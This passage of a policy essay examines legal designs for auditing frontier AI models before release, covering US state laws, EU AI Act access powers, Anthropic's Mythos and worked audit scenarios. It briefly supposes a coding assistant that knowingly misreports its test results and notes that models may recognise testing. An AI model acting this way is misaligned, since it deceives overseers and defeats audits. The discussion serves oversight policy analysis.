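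SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger it, because the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

California's new laws mainly help to build a supply of auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, its sponsor, describes the bill's framework as voluntary and flexible. CIO Dive reports that auditors on AB 1405's register will have to meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity. A developer that doesn't want an audit can ignore the verification scheme, but a later law could require developers to use auditors on the register.

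Federal bills may change before Congress votes on them, if it ever does. Besides the FRONTIER Act, DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act as a sign that legislators elsewhere are considering independent audits. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) have already signed the White House Accord, but it is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump presented it as a way for companies to "self-police".

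### The European Commission and Claude Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test it. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had not been given access. Officials had met Anthropic four or five times, but a spokesman said it was too early to speculate about access and avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had formally requested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

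In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The Commission confirmed the talks on 1 June, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian report based on the *Financial Times*, mentions the unexpected question of how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model.

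StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, reports that EU access also needed American approval and that Washington at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. The White House later restricted foreign access to Mythos and then eased the restrictions, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard.

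On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' headline was *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then the latest version was Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Anthropic released 5.2 in November.

The EU's access power was not yet available in May, because the European Commission could enforce its rules on providers of the most advanced models only from 2 August. Even after that date, its spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal demand. The access also went to a cybersecurity agency, not to the AI Office, which carries out evaluations under Article 92. The delay therefore shows how little a regulator can do without an enforceable power, but it is not evidence that the EU's access power is ineffective.

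The case shows that the law has to settle whether a developer can release a model when another government forbids the developer to give access. A strict condition would keep the model off the EU market until the governments agree. That would put pressure on both governments, but European customers would go without the model. The right of access should also carry over to each new version, so that an agency doesn't spend months negotiating access to a model the company has already replaced.

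### Three rules and one release

A law could require a developer to give auditors access, to complete an audit, or to pass one. Suppose the company with the coding assistant finishes a new version on 1 March 2027 and wants to release it at once. The audit takes ten weeks, until 10 May. The auditor finds that, after fine-tuning, the model completes two of the 50 attacks that the company said it could not complete, but cannot determine whether the model knowingly misreports its test results.

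If the law requires only access, the company can open its model and records on 1 March and release the assistant the same day. The auditor then discovers the attacks while customers are using the assistant. The regulator can order changes, but by then anyone who wanted to misuse the model has had up to ten weeks to do so. The law could instead require companies to give auditors access 20 working days before release, which would probably be enough time to find the most obvious faults.

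If the company only has to complete an audit, it releases the assistant on 10 May, along with a report of both findings. It doesn't have to fix anything. Customers can decide not to buy the assistant, but the people an attack would harm may not be customers.

If the company has to pass the audit, the two successful attacks stop the release. The company could strengthen its filters and claim instead that the filters block the attacks in everyday use. If the auditor takes four weeks to test the new claim and the regulator takes two to decide, the earliest release date is 21 June. The undecided claim could delay the release much longer, because there may be no method for settling it.

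| | Access must be given | Audit must be completed | Audit must be passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest release | 1 March | 10 May | 21 June, if the undecided claim doesn't block it |
| The two attacks | Come to light after release | Appear in the report at release | Must be dealt with before release |
| The undecided claim | Has no effect on release | Appears in the report | Depends on what the law says about doubt |
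| Nearest existing rule | Article 92, once the Commission asks | The Illinois audit, though no release waits for it | Annex VII |

#### Are the methods good enough?

Opponents of a mandate can argue that methods for examining internals are too immature to decide whether a company may sell its product. This objection is much stronger against a rule that the company must pass. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases have a serious fault, and the audit catches 60% of those but also fails 10% of the sound ones. It would then block

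0.6 × 10 = 6 faulty releases and 0.1 × 90 = 9 sound ones.

Nine of the 15 blocked models would be sound, and four faulty models would reach customers with a certificate. If companies only had to complete the audit rather than pass it, the same errors would mislead readers of the results but would not keep sound models off the market.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every claim. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, even if nobody understands its activations. A law could therefore require companies to pass the reliable tests and only to complete the others. For claims about hidden intentions, where interpretability remains unreliable, requiring companies to give auditors access and publish the results is easier to defend than requiring them to prove that the model is honest.

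#### Delay and cost

Ten weeks is a long time for companies that update their models often. A ten-week examination of Mythos 5.1 that began on 10 September would have ended on 19 November, ten days after Anthropic released the next version. Starting the examination on a late checkpoint would save only some of that time.

Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds security flaws is useful to defenders, who would have to wait for it while attackers used other tools. The law could let a few vetted defenders use the model during the audit, much as Anthropic limited access to Mythos at first. It should then treat their use as part of the release and require them to report incidents.

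### Which systems the condition covers

The Illinois Act counts a model as a frontier model if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion such parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the line. If reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Illinois counts such later training, so a company can't escape by calling it a separate project.

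Computing power is a convenient trigger for required access because companies can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. A smaller model may learn a dangerous skill from a larger model's outputs, while a very large one may only translate text. The law could add a second trigger for any model that succeeds on a published list of dangerous tasks, and a third for uses such as diagnosis or lending, where even a small model can do serious harm.

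#### Large and small developers

A fixed audit cost is a bigger burden for a small company. A $1 million moderate-assurance audit costs 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $5 million. The Illinois revenue threshold spares the start-up this cost, but it also leaves the start-up's model unaudited, even if the model is dangerous.

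Fines can also favour large companies. Article 101 limits them to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover, while a provider with a turnover of €100 million faces up to €15 million, or 15%. The Commission has to keep each fine proportionate, which should reduce the difference in practice. To prevent audits from favouring large companies, a government could pay for small developers' audits from a fund that all developers contribute to in proportion to revenue.

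#### Models that only the company uses

Under the Illinois Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Internal use does not count as deployment, but the developer must still describe how it manages the catastrophic risks of that use, and must normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months.

A condition that covered only outside release would miss serious risks from models used only inside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to such models even if the developer never offers them to anyone else. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a related US proposal from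 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

A law could require an audit before a developer lets a new model change training code, reach the internet or act without a person's approval. Until then, the developer could test the model freely in a closed environment. The law can't require an audit before the model runs at all, because nobody can examine a model without running it.

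#### Models with public weights

A recall under Article 93 could stop companies from offering a model with public weights, but it would not remove the copies people had already made. If the condition applies to such models, the audit has to happen before the weights are published. The auditor should also assume that users will remove the safeguards, so the claim about the assistant's filters would be irrelevant to the audit.

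If the weights are already public, an access requirement can still apply to a company that builds a high-stakes service on them. If a hospital's supplier uses an open model, an auditor can download and examine the weights without anyone's permission, but may not be able to get the training records from a developer in another country. The regulator has to decide whether the hospital can use the model when nobody has checked how it was trained. A reasonable law would allow this for drafting letters but not for prescribing medicines.

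### Setting the access and enforcing it

Someone has to decide what the auditor receives. If the developer decides, the law adds little to a voluntary agreement, but a statute that lists every tool will become outdated as methods change. The Illinois phrase "reasonably necessary" can cover new methods, but the Act's audit section does not specify who settles disputes over what the phrase includes.

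The EU's approach is more practical because the Commission states the purpose of each evaluation and then names the access required. Regulators elsewhere could do the same for each claim, letting the auditor propose the access and the company reply. The rule should also cover data and computing power, as Goyal and colleagues recommend.

Speed can matter as much as the kind of access. If each of the 3,000 long runs planned for the 50 attacks lasted two hours, they would take 250 days if the company allowed only one at a time, but five days if it allowed 50 at once. The Commission can set a minimum capacity so that a company can't grant access that is too slow to use.

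#### Deadlines and refusal

The company and the auditor both need deadlines. The company might have ten working days to provide the model and records, and the auditor ten weeks to report. If the company is late, the auditor's ten weeks should pause until the company delivers. If the auditor is late without a good reason, the regulator could decide on the evidence available, so that a slow auditor can't block deployment indefinitely.

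A fine alone may not secure access. Suppose a release earns €60 million a week, and refusing an audit lets the company launch ten weeks earlier, for a gain of €600 million. If the company's turnover is €10 billion and fines are capped at 3% of turnover, the largest fine is €300 million, so the company profits from refusing even if it is certain to be fined. If it cannot release the system until the auditor has access, it gains nothing by withholding that access. The law should treat a partial answer, such as weights without the requested logs, as a refusal unless the auditor accepts it.

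#### Trade secrets

Developers object that a legal duty would expose trade secrets to more people than voluntary agreements do. Illinois addresses this by letting companies require auditors to work on company premises and restrict note taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits are sensible for the model's weights, but if they applied to everything, an auditor could be unable to prove later what the evidence was. The company should therefore keep a sealed copy of the auditor's notes for the regulator.

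Article 74 and Annex VII protect secrets by making auditors try documents and ordinary tests first. This order works for claims that documents can settle. But no document will show whether the assistant had the right information when it misreported a test, and an auditor who had to exhaust other methods would lose weeks before asking for the activations. The law should allow immediate access when a claim cannot be tested without it. Refusing that access would still leave secrets at risk because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people can extract training data or copy some of a model's abilities through an ordinary API.

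#### Misuse by the state

A government that can demand a model's weights could keep a copy, and a model that finds security flaws can also be used to break into computers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 US officials were considering a plan for the National Security Agency to help oversee reviews of new models. The agency, which has its own reasons to break into computers, would then see powerful hacking tools before anyone else.

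The EU can switch off logging to stop the developer from learning the tests, but this also removes the developer's best evidence if an official copies the weights. A court or another independent body could hold an encrypted log and open it only if someone alleges misuse. The law should also keep evaluation separate from intelligence work, forbid any use of the model except evaluation, and have officials examine weights on the developer's premises unless they can show a need to move them.

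A government could also delay a release to punish a company it dislikes. Published criteria, deadlines and written reasons would make such a delay easier to challenge in court.

### Who decides on the release

An auditor who can block a release has to weigh the risk to the public against the product's benefits, as well as report evidence. While the Illinois bill was in committee, the industry group TechNet objected to letting private actors make such judgements, as WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, had complained that nothing in an earlier version would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who qualifies.

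The objection is a good reason to have the auditor report what the evidence supports and leave the decision to a public authority that can answer to a court. Under Annex VII, by contrast, the notified body makes both judgements. The company can choose which body to approach, though it has to declare that it has not applied to another one, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient verdict.

Leaving the decision to the developer would avoid this problem but weaken the audit. Hatheway criticised the White House plan partly because a review would not necessarily block a model, and argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is a fair criticism of a private review that the company is free to ignore, but it is too sweeping for an audit with a public report, because customers and courts can use the findings.

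#### When the finding is inconclusive

The law has to specify what happens when an auditor can neither confirm nor refute a claim. If it allows release in such cases, a developer gains by making its system hard to examine, but blocking release could keep almost every frontier model off the market because today's methods are weak.

A regulator can compare the expected harm from release with the cost of waiting. If p is the probability that a serious fault remains, H the harm it would cause and C the cost of delay, waiting is worthwhile when

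p × H > C,

provided that further work during the delay would probably find the fault. With p at 2% and H at $5 billion, the expected harm is $100 million, so a delay that cost $40 million would be justified. The figures are invented, and real estimates of p will often be little better than guesses. The comparison still helps, because it forces people to say which of the numbers they disagree about.

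The regulator could also approve a limited release. It might let the assistant write code but not run commands without approval, and require a new audit after six months. But if the doubt arose because the company withheld evidence, the regulator should refuse.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Operators in industries such as nuclear power already write them. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases in AI, and Reuters reported that the company was pressing for mandatory national safety rules.

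For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that selling it will not give customers significant help with serious cyberattacks. The company could support this in two ways:

- The model cannot carry out such attacks, even without safeguards.
- The safeguards reliably stop customers from using the model for them.

Once the auditor gets the model to complete two attacks, the company can no longer argue that the model is incapable of them, and its case depends entirely on the safeguards. The auditor then needs the filters, their scores and records of live traffic more than the activations. A written argument therefore helps the auditor decide what access to request and whether a particular doubt matters.

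But the company writes the safety case and can leave out evidence against it. If the law only required developers to file safety cases, readers would have the same difficulty as they do with system cards. An auditor with access can look for what was left out. OpenAI's proposal is compatible with any of the three rules, since a regulator could let auditors inspect the evidence, require them to finish a review, or refuse release until the argument succeeds.

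### A comparison with medicines

Hatheway contrasts AI with medicines, which companies must test under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show that the drug works and is safe enough for its intended use. It runs clinical trials, submits the results and manufacturing details, and waits for the agency's decision. If the evidence falls short, the FDA sends a letter explaining why, and the company can do more work and apply again.

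Some of this would transfer well to AI. Drug companies pay fees for the review but don't choose the reviewers, and a small company can get the fee for its first application waived. If the owner of a drug factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, US law treats the drugs made there as adulterated, and nobody may sell them. An AI law could similarly treat a model as unapproved whenever its developer refuses access, without requiring anyone to prove that the model is dangerous.

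The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious condition on incomplete evidence. Under accelerated approval, it can accept an early sign of benefit, require further trials, and withdraw approval if those fail. This resembles a limited release of the assistant with a second audit. But the FDA accepts the uncertainty because patients have an urgent need, which is a stronger reason than a company's wish to beat a competitor.

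Medicines are easier to judge than AI models in other respects. Researchers can decide before a drug trial which outcome they will count, such as the number of strokes within a year, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is deceptive. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Finally, a drug stays the same for years, so a standard review of about ten months is tolerable, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

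The comparison therefore supports the legal structure of licensing more than it supports licensing every frontier model now. A regulator can copy the consequence for refusing inspection, the independent choice of reviewers and the practice of giving written reasons before the science is ready for a full pass-or-fail decision.

### Changes and appeals

A release condition means little if a company can pass an audit and then alter the system. Under Annex VII, the company tells the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or a new assessment is necessary. Developers change AI products too often for an outsider to approve every one in advance, so the rule could depend on the kind of change:

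| Change to the coding assistant | What happens |
|---|---|
| Faster hardware that gives the same outputs | The company records it, and the auditor checks a sample later |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The auditor repeats the affected tests before release |
| Further training on new data | The auditor repeats the main tests, and more if the results differ |
| A new base model | The company needs a new audit |
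| An urgent security fix | The company releases it at once, and the auditor checks it within ten working days |
| A serious incident | The regulator reopens any finding that the incident calls into doubt |

Several small changes can add up to a large one, so the regulator should compare each version with the last one the auditor examined in full, not only with the previous week's.

A company also needs a way to challenge mistakes. A second team can repeat a disputed test on the same version, while a court or tribunal can review the regulator's reasons for judging a risk too high. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but a successful appeal may come too late if a competitor has already overtaken the product. The law could require a first ruling on a blocked release within 20 working days. The model should normally stay off the market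 during that time, because a court can more easily order compensation for lost sales than take back published weights.

People who would bear the risk may want to appeal an approval. The Commission's procedure gives a more limited role to a company that builds on someone else's model. If the company's complaint led to proceedings, it can comment before the Commission closes them. An AI licensing law could extend the same right to a hospital that uses the assistant, or to a public-interest group, if it identifies a specific error in the audit.
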